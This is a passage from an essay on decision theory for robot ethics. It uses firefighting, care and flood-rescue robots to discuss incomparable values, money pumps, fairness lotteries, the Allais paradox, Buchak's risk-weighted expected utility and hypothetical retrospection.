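He overstates the problem of speed. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner for self-driving cars recalculates everyone's risk at each time step while the car is moving. But it can do so only because its cost function has few terms, none of which covers whether people will trust the car in the future.

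Storing cases also does not remove the need for good utilities, because the robot uses those utilities when it reviews its decisions. If a robot nanny still scored a rescue at 0.5 and a child in the water at −0.2, it would find that pushing a child in and then rescuing the child had a positive total, and it would store the push as an example to follow.

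## When neither option is better and they are not equal

To repair the robot nanny's utilities, its designer has to say which of two histories is worse, or that they are equally bad. The completeness axiom requires such an answer for every pair of options, but the answers don't all have to be worked out in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) compares the agent to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing a list of sums. A robot with a formula for scoring outcomes satisfies completeness in the same way, but there may not always be a right answer for the formula to give.

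### Two fingers and a church

Suppose a firefighting robot has time either to free a worker whose hand is stuck under a fallen beam or to keep the fire away from an empty twelfth-century wooden church, but not both. The worker will permanently lose the use of two fingers if the robot protects the church, and the church will burn down if the robot frees her.

The German ethics commission's rule for self-driving cars would put the worker first. So would lexical priority for people over property, which the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", according to Andersson and Hsieh. But someone who would save a life before any building may still be unable to say whether two fingers matter more than the church. (Readers who find the choice easy can make the injury smaller or the building more important.)

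We can check whether the two rescues are equally good with the small-improvement test, which adds a little to one side. Suppose the robot could save a pair of old candlesticks along with the church, which would be slightly better than saving the church alone. If saving the fingers were exactly as good as saving the church, then saving the church and the candlesticks would be better than saving the fingers, but it does not seem to be. So the two rescues are not equal, and if neither is better than the other, completeness fails.

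No single utility function can represent the judgement that neither option is better and they are not equal. If rescuing the worker and the alternative rescue each score 100, and saving the candlesticks adds 0.01 to the alternative, a robot that maximises expected utility leaves the worker because of the candlesticks.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer one if a dollar is added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg need not create one. This second case is a preferential gap. An agent with a gap can still choose, perhaps by tossing a coin, so a robot may always choose something even though its preferences are incomplete.

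### Why the candlesticks do not settle it

Perhaps one rescue is better and we do not know which. If the church might be worth far more or far less than the fingers, learning that the candlesticks are at stake too hardly helps us decide. In that case, the test shows only that people do not know the values, and completeness could still be true of the values themselves.

However, ignorance does not explain why a robot should disregard the candlesticks. A designer who is unsure of the church's value can give each possible value a probability and take the weighted average. If the averages for the two rescues are equal, the candlesticks decide between them, and if the averages differ, one rescue was already better without the candlesticks.

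According to Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, most philosophers have followed Joseph Raz, who holds that two things are incomparable if it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equally good. John Broome thinks that the comparison is vague instead. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2022) illustrates his view with a range of churches. Some are more impressive than Stonehenge, some are less impressive, and for those in the middle it is indeterminate which is more impressive. The same can be done with a range of buildings from a great cathedral down to a garden shed. Saving the cathedral is better than saving a person's fingers, and saving the fingers is better than saving the shed. For some buildings in between, it is neither true nor false that saving them is better,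 much as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

Broome also argued that vagueness rules out Raz's kind of incomparability. Suppose the buildings in the middle are incomparable with the fingers in Raz's sense. The boundary between them and the better buildings is surely vague. So there is a church for which it is false that saving the fingers is better, but not quite false that saving the church is better. Broome thinks this asymmetry makes saving the church better, which contradicts the assumption that the case was vague. Rabinowicz doubts this argument in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) and gives a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability.

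Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. One of her arguments starts from a case like the shed. Saving the shed is clearly worse than saving the fingers, so the two are comparable. The shed could be improved in tiny steps until it is as good as the church. If no tiny step can make comparable things incomparable, the church is comparable with the fingers too. Saving the church is neither better nor worse than saving the fingers, nor equally good, so the two must be on a par.

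In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that "comparable with" is vague, so Chang's argument has the same fault as the paradox of the heap. Chang foresaw the danger, but Elson thinks her defence deals with only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. This seems a serious problem, because the argument relies on its tiny steps to be persuasive.

A designer may not need to choose between Raz, Broome and Chang, because on all three views, scores of 100 and 100.01 are more precise than the values they are supposed to represent.

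### Can a robot recognise a hard choice?

Laitinen and Sahlgren make four claims about what such cases mean for robots. The first is that comparison is rarely impossible. One cannot compare the number 54 with the colour green for tastiness, but Chang showed that one can compare composers with sculptors for creativity. Mozart and Michelangelo may be hard to rank, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. Similarly, a robot can rank the worker's fingers above the shed, so it need not freeze whenever a person and a building are both in danger. This result is modest because the choice between the fingers and the church remains as hard as before.

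They also claim that a robot cannot infer differences in value directly from differences in measurable features. A tenth car adds little to the usefulness of the first, and a machine that lacks one part may be worthless as a machine. A big flea is smaller than a small elephant. Stockholm and Gothenburg are equally in Sweden, even though their distances from the border differ. All this is true, but a utility function can allow for it, as Bernoulli's did for the diminishing value of extra wealth. The claim is a reason for engineers not to score a church by its floor area.

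Third, they claim that parity would make implementation much harder because it is not transitive. Michelangelo may be on a par with Mozart, and Mozart with a slightly improved Michelangelo, but the improved Michelangelo is better than the original. A machine that learned about parity from human judgements would therefore need data about each pair of items, rather than a score for each item. With 1,000 items, there are 499,500 pairs. They think that a rival theory that kept all comparisons transitive would be much easier to implement.

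Broome's and Raz's views share this difficulty with parity. On Broome's view, it is indeterminate whether saving the church is better than saving the fingers, and it remains indeterminate if the candlesticks are saved with the church. But saving the church with the candlesticks is determinately better than saving it without them. On Raz's view, "incomparable" fails to be transitive in the same way. "Better than" can remain transitive on all three views. A robot does not need to store a verdict for every pair, since it can work out the gaps in the ranking from a few scores for each item.

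Chang thinks that a person facing a hard choice between options on a par, such as careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to pursue it, much as making a promise creates a reason to keep it. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots cannot do this, because they have no will or personal authority that others should respect.

They don't think designers can make the commitment for the robot either. If the designers program it always to prefer the church to two fingers, it will not recognise the choice as hard, and new hard choices will arise, for example between the church and three fingers. They also doubt that designers have the authority to make the commitment. A manufacturer that rigs a voting machine exercises power over an election, but it does not cast the citizens' votes. A user could make the choice if the robot stopped and phoned,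 but this would make the robot less autonomous, and the church might burn during the call.

They are right about the manufacturer. But a town that runs a fire brigade already has to decide what its crews should save first, and it can give a robot the same standing orders. Such orders will not cover every case, but they may leave far fewer hard ones. The worker could fairly complain if a software company had decided how much her fingers matter, but she would have less reason to complain about a rule her town had debated and adopted.

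### Money pumps

The main argument that a rational agent must have complete and transitive preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. This happened to the robot trolley driver, which kept paying to switch tracks because its preferences were circular.

Gustafsson imagines a professor in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. He prefers this to an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars, and he prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at 6,000 dollars. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays so much more. The dean charges him 20 dollars for each exchange, first from the full professorship to the assistant one, then to the associate one, and then back to the full one.

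A professor who knew what was coming could avoid this. He would foresee that accepting the associate professorship would lead him to buy back the full one, and he prefers the assistant professorship to that. So he would stop after the first trade. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers:

1. The dean asks for 20 dollars to leave the full professorship in place and end the meeting.
2. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to exchange it for the associate professorship.
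3. If he refuses again, the dean offers to exchange it for the assistant professorship.

At step 3 the professor would accept. Step 2 is therefore in effect a choice between the associate and the assistant professorship, and he would take the associate professorship. Step 1 is then a choice between the associate professorship and the full professorship less 20 dollars. He prefers the full professorship, so he pays the 20 dollars, although he could have kept it for nothing by refusing every offer.

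He could resolve at the start to refuse everything. But at step 3 he would have to turn down a job that he prefers, all things considered, to the one he has. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational. A designer could program a robot to keep such resolutions, but it would be simpler to remove the circle from its preferences.

### A pump for gaps

The fire-fighting robot's preferences are incomplete rather than cyclic. Suppose it is at the church door, in time to save both the church and the candlesticks, when an officer asks it to save the worker's fingers instead. It does not prefer the church and candlesticks to her fingers, so it goes. Halfway there, another officer asks it to turn back. The candlesticks have melted by now, but the robot can still save the church. It does not prefer her fingers to the church alone, so it turns back. It ends up saving only the church, which is worse than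 if it had stayed and saved both the church and the candlesticks.

The robot's preferences did not require it to agree to either request, whereas the professor's preferences required him to pay. Thornley adds that the robot can protect itself completely with a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has turned down the church with the candlesticks, it will not choose the church without them, so it carries on to the worker.

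Thornley shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, if the agent knows which offers are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. The policy would make the robot act against its preferences only if its one remaining alternative were even worse than the church alone. But that alternative would then also be worse than the church with the candlesticks, so a robot that looked ahead would not have left the church door.

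Thornley disputes the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems prove an advanced AI system must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else lose things it values for nothing. He replies that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such losses, and that the money pump for completeness works only if the agent doesn't follow his policy. The philosopher Adam Bales has also argued that avoiding exploitation doesn't imply maximising expected utility. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so if completeness fails, they are in doubt too. Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences, however, does not assume completeness.

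Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump doesn't force anyone to lose anything. He thinks the robot's mistake was to leave the church door, because doing so risked a worse result with no chance of a better one. He then constructs a pump that exploits agents who avoid such risks. In a version for the robot, it receives an offer at each step, and the last column shows what happens if it refuses.

| Step | The robot can save | If it refuses |
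|---|---|---|
| 1 | The church without its candlesticks | Step 2 |
| 2 | The church without its candlesticks or its bell | Step 3 |
| 3 | The worker's fingers | Step 4 |
| 4 | The worker's fingers, though she gets a bruise | It saves the whole church |

At step 4 the robot might choose either option, because it does not rank them. At step 3, refusing could therefore lead to the bruise but not to anything the robot prefers to the worker's fingers, so a cautious robot would accept. At step 2 it might again choose either option, the fingers or a church without candlesticks or bell. At step 1, refusing could therefore lead to the loss of the bell but not to anything the robot prefers to the offer, so it accepts. It has given up the candlesticks, although it could have saved the whole church by refusing every time.

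A robot with Thornley's policy also avoids this pump. If it refuses at step 1, it will not accept the worse offer at step 2, and if it refuses the fingers at step 3, it will not accept them with a bruise at step 4. It ends up with either the whole church or the worker's fingers without the bruise.

Gustafsson replies that a rational agent has no reason to keep to the policy. At step 4, the robot can no longer free the worker without a bruise. Its earlier chance to do so is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film. If the robot does not prefer the whole church to the fingers with a bruise, he sees nothing irrational about choosing the fingers with a bruise.

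This is a reasonable point about what rationality requires of a person, but it matters less to a designer, who can build the policy into the robot simply because it prevents losses. The practical drawback is that the robot must keep a record of what it has turned down. Two robots with the same software and the same choices may act differently because one turned down a pair of candlesticks ten minutes ago. If another robot takes over halfway, it needs that record too.

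### Several utility functions at once

One can drop the completeness axiom and still calculate expected utilities. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann studied agents that satisfy versions of the other axioms but may leave some options unranked. He showed that there is a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whatever the agent prefers. But the function also gives different numbers to options the agent does not rank, so one cannot tell from the numbers alone which options are unranked.

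The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions, $\mathcal U$. If an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set for which the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

$$\sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o)\;\ge\;\sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o)\quad\text{for every }u\text{ in }\mathcal U$$

The agent prefers X if at least one function gives X a strictly higher total and none gives Y a higher total. If some functions favour X and others favour Y, there is a gap.

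The next table lists three utility functions for the fire-fighting robot, each assigning a different value to old buildings. The numbers are invented, and losing everything scores 0 in each column.

| What the robot saves | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's fingers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The church | 60 | 100 | 150 |
| The church and its candlesticks | 61 | 101 | 151 |
| A garden shed | 1 | 2 | 3 |

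All three functions rank the fingers above the shed, and the church with the candlesticks above the church alone. The fingers rank above the church on "low" and below it on "high", and adding the candlesticks doesn't change this. So the robot gives the same answers as a person who takes the small-improvement test. Even with thousands of items, it needs only three numbers for each, rather than a verdict on every pair. Rabinowicz also notes that lists of numbers might represent things that single numbers cannot.

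A simpler idea is to give each item a range, such as 60 to 150 for the church, and to count one item as better only if its whole range is higher. But the range for the church with its candlesticks would be 61 to 151, which overlaps with 60 to 150, so the robot could not tell that saving the candlesticks as well is an improvement. A set of functions avoids this problem because the robot compares the two outcomes using one function at a time. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges cannot represent parity at all.

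The set can also rank the options under uncertainty. If the robot is certain to free the worker but has only a 30% chance of saving the church, the church scores 18, 30 and 45, so the robot goes to the worker. It does so whenever the chance of saving the church is below two in three. If it is certain to save the church, it goes there whenever its chance of saving the worker's fingers is 60% or less. When one rescue is certain and the chance of the other is above its limit, the set does not rank the options.

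The limits themselves seem too exact, since someone who doubts that the church is worth exactly 100 may also doubt that its lowest reasonable value is exactly 60. Broome would expect the edges of the gap to be vague. The designer still has to choose which functions to include, with enough to reveal the hard choices but not so many that every choice becomes hard.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built on multi-objective optimisation are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. One common optimisation method sets no exchange rate between objectives and discards an option only if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are to prevent injuries and to preserve buildings, the method discards neither saving a person's fingers nor saving a shed. It therefore gives the robot no way to distinguish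 an easy choice from a hard one.

### When the functions disagree

All three functions rank doing nothing last, so a gap in the ranking doesn't justify inaction. If there is time, the robot can ask someone. If not, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest it might treat both options as good enough and toss a coin, although they say this needs a closer look.

Tossing a coin works well for one fire but less well for several. Suppose a robot attends two fires. At the first, it can certainly free a worker's hand or take a 70% chance of saving a church. At the second, it can certainly save a similar church or take a 65% chance of freeing a hand. At both fires, the utility functions disagree about which option is better. If the robot tosses a coin each time, there is a one-in-four chance that it takes the gamble at both fires. On average, those two gambles save 0.7 of a church and 0.65 of a hand. The two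 certain options would have saved one of each.

Thornley's policy would prevent this if the robot knew about both fires in advance, or remembered the first one when it reached the second. But if different robots attended the two fires, they would have to share a record of everything the fleet had turned down. Using the same function from the set at every fire is simpler. The robots then never make a combination of choices that all the functions rank below another available combination.

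If the town uses the middle function, the fingers and the church are equal in value, so whether the worker keeps the use of her fingers again depends on the candlesticks. The town could instead order its robots to help the person whenever the functions give different rankings, so that they leave a worker for a church only when every function in the set ranks the church higher. When the choice is between a hand and a church, this rule is the same as always using the low function, so it avoids the bad combination at the two fires. Residents could still argue that 60 is too high or too low.

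## One treatment and two patients: fairness, risk and independence

A robot that cannot rank a worker's hand against a church might toss a coin because it has no better way to choose. But when two people have equal claims to something only one of them can have, many people think a coin toss is the best way to decide. Expected-utility theory has trouble explaining why, because of its independence axiom.

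Peter Diamond raised this problem against Harsanyi's theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). In a version for robots, a care robot has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Bob, who will each die without it. They are equally ill, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The robot can give the dose to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss a coin.

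### Why the coin adds nothing

Let $u(\text{Ann})$ be the utility of the outcome in which Ann gets the dose, and $u(\text{Bob})$ the utility of the outcome in which Bob gets it. A robot that prefers the toss to both alternatives needs

$$\tfrac12u(\text{Ann})+\tfrac12u(\text{Bob})>u(\text{Ann})\quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12u(\text{Ann})+\tfrac12u(\text{Bob})>u(\text{Bob})$$

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* that this is impossible, because the average of two numbers cannot be greater than both. If the robot values the patients equally, all three options have the same score.

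The independence axiom leads to the same result without numbers. Suppose a coin flip gives the dose to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails. If the robot instead hands the dose directly to Ann, she gets it either way. The two options differ only if the coin lands tails, and in that case the robot is indifferent between saving Bob and saving Ann. So it must be indifferent between flipping the coin and handing Ann the dose.

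The economist Paul Samuelson defended the axiom in 1952 by arguing that heads and tails exclude each other. Wine can improve a steak because one has them together, but a coin never lands both ways, so what the robot would have done on tails should not affect how good its action is on heads. But if Bob loses the toss, he may think it matters that he would have lived had the coin landed the other way.

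Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, side with Bob. They drop independence for the social planner, here the robot, and require it to prefer a coin toss whenever it is indifferent between two options and people disagree about which is better. Together with some other conditions, this implies that the robot's score is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function is

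$$W=a+b+ab$$

where $a$ and $b$ are Ann's and Bob's chances of survival. Handing the dose to Ann scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and a fair toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. A draw that gave Ann a 70% chance would score 1.21.

This robot would toss the coin even if the delay might spoil the drug, in which case both patients would die. The toss scores more than 1 as long as the chance of spoiling is below about 17%. Harsanyi argued in 1975 that giving moral weight to artificial lotteries leads to very counterintuitive policies, and this looks like one of them. A robot whose function had a smaller last term would accept less risk.

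### Unfairness as part of the outcome

John Broome agrees with Samuelson that something that never happens can hardly affect the value of something that does, so he looks for the unfairness in what does happen. According to *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023), he replies to Diamond that if a lottery is fairer, the description of its outcomes should include that fairness. "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" might then score 1, and "Ann gets the dose because the robot picked her" 0.9, with the same scores for Bob. The toss has an expected utility of 1 and picking either patient directly has one of 0.9, so a robot that obeys all four axioms tosses the coin.

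The robot nanny's designer used the same device to penalise pushing, and here too it risks making the theory fit any conduct. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is happy with that result, but Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Holding a fair toss probably counts as a difference under this test, but using the robot's left arm to toss the coin does not. Someone must therefore decide whether it is rational to care about the toss before applying the theory, so the theory cannot settle the dispute between Diamond and Samuelson.

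A more technical problem is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences among all lotteries over the outcomes. These include a lottery that is certain to produce "Ann gets the dose after a toss that she might have lost". Such a lottery is impossible, because if the result is certain, she could not have lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such impossible options among the main worries about redescribing outcomes. They need not be a problem for a designer who enters the utilities directly, since the robot only has to score options it can take.

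The designer still has to decide how much fairness is worth. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that is nothing. By this standard, the robot could be perfectly fair by throwing the drug away. It should not do that, so the value of a life has to outweigh fairness. With the scores above, and 0 if both patients die, the robot would accept up to a 10% chance of spoiling the dose to hold a coin toss. Scoring the unfair outcomes at 0.999 would lower this to 1 in 1,000. The robot would then toss a coin only when doing so added almost no risk of spoiling the dose, which may be all that most supporters of the toss want.

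### Two floods

Caution is another reason to reject independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices between money prizes that has troubled decision theorists ever since. The version below replaces the money with lives.

A dam has burst, and a fleet of rescue robots can follow a safe plan or a bold one. The storm can develop in 100 equally likely ways, numbered 1 to 100. The table gives the number of people saved in two separate floods.

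| Flood and plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flood, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First flood, bold | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second flood, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second flood, bold | 0 | 500 | 0 |

In the first flood, the safe plan saves 100 people for certain. The bold plan has an 89% chance of saving 100, a 10% chance of saving 500 and a 1% chance of saving nobody. In the second flood, the choice is between an 11% chance of saving 100 and a 10% chance of saving 500.

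When the prizes are money, most people take the certain prize in the first choice and the 10% chance of the larger prize in the second. With lives, this means the safe plan in the first flood and the bold plan in the second. Let $u(n)$ be the utility of saving $n$ people. Choosing the safe plan in the first flood requires

$$u(100)>0.89\,u(100)+0.10\,u(500)+0.01\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides gives

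$$0.11\,u(100)>0.10\,u(500)+0.01\,u(0)$$

Choosing the bold plan in the second flood requires

$$0.10\,u(500)+0.90\,u(0)>0.11\,u(100)+0.89\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.10\,u(500)+0.01\,u(0)>0.11\,u(100)$$

This contradicts the result for the first flood, so no utility function produces both choices, whatever value it assigns to the extra 400 people.

The table shows how the choices violate independence. On tickets 12–100, the two plans for each flood have the same result, so those tickets should not affect the decision. Without them, the two floods are identical. Leonard Savage, whose theory includes a version of the independence axiom, violated it when he first saw Allais's problem. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden write in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself that he had made an error.

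One can try redescribing the outcomes here too. Saving nobody may be worse in the first flood than in the second, because in the first the robots could have saved 100 people for certain. A person who chose the bold plan and saved nobody would feel regret, and even if robots feel none, the families of the 100 would have a complaint. But if every life counts equally, the bold plan saves 139 people on average and the safe plan saves 100. Since the complaint has only a 1% chance of arising, it would have to be worse than 3,900 deaths to outweigh the difference of 39 lives. A designer could lower this figure by valuing the extra 400 people less, but that is hard to justify to those people.

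### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

A review of *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses to the Allais paradox: reject expected-utility theory, call the common choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the theory. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she holds that rational decisions depend on an agent's attitude to risk as well as on utilities and probabilities.

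Her rule is easiest to understand after rewriting expected utility, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) does. List an option's possible utilities from worst to best, $u_1\le u_2\le\dots\le u_n$, and let $P_j$ be the probability of getting at least $u_j$. Then

$$EU=u_1+\sum_{j=2}^{n}P_j\,(u_j-u_{j-1})$$

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak replaces the chance with a function of it:

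$$REU=u_1+\sum_{j=2}^{n}r(P_j)\,(u_j-u_{j-1})$$

The risk function $r$ never decreases as the probability rises, with $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability, for example with $r(p)=p^3$. An option's score is then the average result of trying it three times and keeping only the worst outcome.

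Suppose the robots use this function and count every life as 1. For the bold plan in the first flood, the worst outcome is 0. The chance of saving at least 100 people is 0.99, and the chance of saving 400 more is 0.10, so

$$REU=0+0.99^3\times100+0.10^3\times400=97.0+0.4=97.4$$

| Flood and plan | Expected number saved | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| First flood, safe | 100 | 100 |
| First flood, bold | 139 | 97.4 |
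| Second flood, safe | 11 | 0.13 |
| Second flood, bold | 50 | 0.5 |

The robots therefore make the common pair of choices. A milder function, $r(p)=p^2$, would not produce this pair, because the bold plan in the first flood would then score 102. The cubic function makes the robots very cautious in other cases. They would save 13 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 100, since 0.5³ × 100 is 12.5.

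Buchak's rule still has an advantage when lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who would both choose one cup of coffee over an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but does not want to risk having none. Expected-utility theory treats both as valuing the second cup less than the first. Similarly, a robot that maximises expected utility can prefer saving 100 people for certain to an even chance of saving 250 only if it values the last 150 people less than the first 100. Under Buchak's rule, the robot can make the same choice while counting everyone equally.

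It also avoids a strange result about property. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that some expected-utility maximisers who are slightly cautious about small sums must be absurdly cautious about large ones. If a robot trading for its owner would refuse, however rich the owner was, an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, it would also have to refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining a billion.

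But Buchak's rule does not explain why a coin toss is fairer. If the robot with the single dose scores either patient's survival as 1, the worst and best results of the toss are both 1, so the toss's risk-weighted score is also 1. Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a planner who applies the rule to each patient separately and adds the results. With $r(p)=p^2$, an even chance of the dose contributes 0.25 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob. The toss then totals 0.5, half the score for giving the dose to Ann.

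They prefer a theory in which chances are themselves goods. A half chance of the dose could then be worth 0.6 to each patient, and the toss would be worth 1.2 in total. They admit that this theory may be too permissive without further constraints.

### Choices made in sequence

The main argument for independence today concerns decisions made over time. Suppose that in the first flood, before the boats leave, the robots will learn from a forecast whether the storm is on one of tickets 12–100. If it is, both plans save 100 people. If it is not, the robots can save 100 people for certain or take a 10-in-11 chance of saving 500. With the cubic function, that gamble scores (10/11)³ × 500, or about 376, so they will choose the bold plan.

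The robots can work this out before the forecast arrives. At that point, waiting for it amounts to choosing the bold plan, which scores 97.4, less than the safe plan's 100. They would therefore rather not receive the forecast, although it is free. If they could not avoid receiving it, but could send half-equipped boats immediately and save 98 people for certain, they would send the boats. Yet waiting and then using the safe plan would have saved 100 people, whatever the forecast said.

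An expected-utility maximiser never gets into this position. Tickets 12–100 add the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, so ruling those tickets out cannot change which plan is better. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will either make plans it later abandons or fail to be "consequentialist", which here means deciding at each point only by the consequences still possible.

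Many defenders of rules like Buchak's are willing to give up consequentialism in this sense. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can make a plan and stick to it, even if it would choose differently without the plan. The economist Mark Machina replied to the sequential argument in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat. Once the coin has landed, the loser cannot demand another toss, because he has had his chance. The robot with the quadratic function needs the same principle. After the coin lands heads, giving the dose to Ann still scores 1 and a new toss still scores 1.25, so a robot that ignored the past would keep tossing, and both patients would die.

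A designer can program a robot to stick to a plan, but this is less attractive in the flood than at the bedside. Ann has won a fair draw, which gives her a claim that Bob lacks. Nobody gains a claim of that kind when the forecast rules out tickets 12–100. Robots that kept to the safe plan would save 100 people when they could save about 455 on average, all because of storms that the forecast has ruled out. The people left on the roofs could reasonably object that those storms are irrelevant to them. So the sequential argument is strong against Buchak's treatment of the flood, but much weaker as a case that a coin toss is pointless.

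### One flood or a thousand

The long-run argument for expected utility also favours the bold plan. In a single flood, the bold plan has a 10% chance of saving more people than the safe plan and a 1% chance of saving fewer. Over ten independent floods, it has about a 65% chance of saving more in total and about a 4% chance of saving fewer. Over a hundred, its chance of saving fewer is about 1 in 50,000. A fleet that attends a thousand floods will save about 139,000 people with the bold plan and 100,000 with the safe one.

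Even robots with the cubic risk function should choose the bold plan here. If they score the thousand floods as one large gamble, the bold plan scores about 136,000, because three tries at such a long series would all end close to the average. But if each robot scores its own flood separately, all of them choose the safe plan and about 39,000 more people die. A designer who wants cautious robots should therefore apply the risk function to the fleet's whole record. For frequent, independent decisions, this leads to nearly the same choices as expected utility.

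However, the floods have to be independent. If one storm hits a thousand valleys at once and the outcome in all of them depends on a single ticket, the bold plan has a 1% chance of saving nobody, whereas the safe plan would save 100,000. Having many robots in many places does not reduce this risk.

Some decisions come up only once, such as whether to open a floodgate above a city. Good and bad luck will even out across a robot's many different decisions if the stakes are similar. But avoiding a thousand spilled drinks cannot make up for a drowned city, so the average is a poor guide to what will actually happen when the stakes differ that much. Maximising expected utility may still be right for the floodgate decision, but the case for it has to come from the axioms or from the sequential argument.

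### Defending a choice in hindsight

After a catastrophe, people will ask the robot's makers to justify what it did. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) have a machine consider, before it acts, how its choice could be justified afterwards. They adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who illustrates it with a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a free holiday in Hawaii. One should toss the coin, because someone who loses can still defend having chosen an even chance of the holiday, which was worth far more than an apple, while someone who took the apple cannot defend having passed up that chance.

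The program starts with a list of each action's possible courses of events, with probabilities. Its users can give these as numbers or in words such as "probable", which stands for 75%, give or take 12. The program then compares every course of events with those that might follow from the other actions, and asks two questions about each moral principle:

1. Did this course of events turn out worse by that principle?
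2. Did the action also have worse prospects by that principle beforehand?

If both answers are yes, the program marks the course of events as indefensible. It chooses an action that is defensible however things turn out. If no such action exists, it chooses the action with the highest total probability of ending defensibly.

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on one imaginary case. A student uses an automated university library the night before an exam, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending it would use their data without their consent. If the system recommends the book, the student has a 60% chance of using it, which would raise the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. The overall chance of passing is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out.

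| What counts | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring the book | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, 1; discovery, −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, 1; discovery, −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Discovery, which outranks passing | No single total | No single total | Ignore |
| Passing, 1; a ban on misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

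In the first three tests, the program chose the action with the higher expected utility. It always will when the only principle is a single scale of utility, because the second question can always be answered for that action and not for the others. If every life counts equally, the program would therefore choose the bold plan in both floods. The program also gives a justification that people may find easier to follow than a sum, but Kolker and colleagues did not test this.

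The last two tests show other uses of the method. When discovery outranks passing, the library's output is to ignore the book, however unlikely discovery is. This is another case of lexical priority. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge the problem, doubting that a tiny chance of a holiday could justify giving up a lifetime's supply of apples.

With the ban on misusing data, recommending the book is always indefensible. Ignoring it is defensible only if the student passes, since a student who fails can complain that the book would have improved the odds. Ignoring the book therefore has a 30% chance of being defensible, so the program leaves the student without it, even though that choice is probably indefensible too.

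The same kind of rule would let the program justify Diamond's coin toss. If saving either patient counts as 1 and nothing else matters, the program scores simply giving the dose to Ann as highly as tossing a coin. If the designer adds a rule against denying a chance to someone with an equal claim, the robot can justify the toss to whoever loses it, but it can't justify simply giving the dose to Ann, because Bob never had a chance.

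## The rates at which language models trade lives for other goods

An engineer who lets a language model choose a robot's actions may never write down what the robot is allowed to trade for what, as the designer of a cost function or a hard constraint does. A language model is a program trained on an enormous number of examples to predict text, and its developer then trains it further to give helpful answers. Given a description of a puddle on the kitchen floor and a vase in the robot's gripper, it may output "wipe the floor", although nobody gave it a number for a broken vase or a fall. Its choices can still imply exchange rates, and the engineer may not know what they are.

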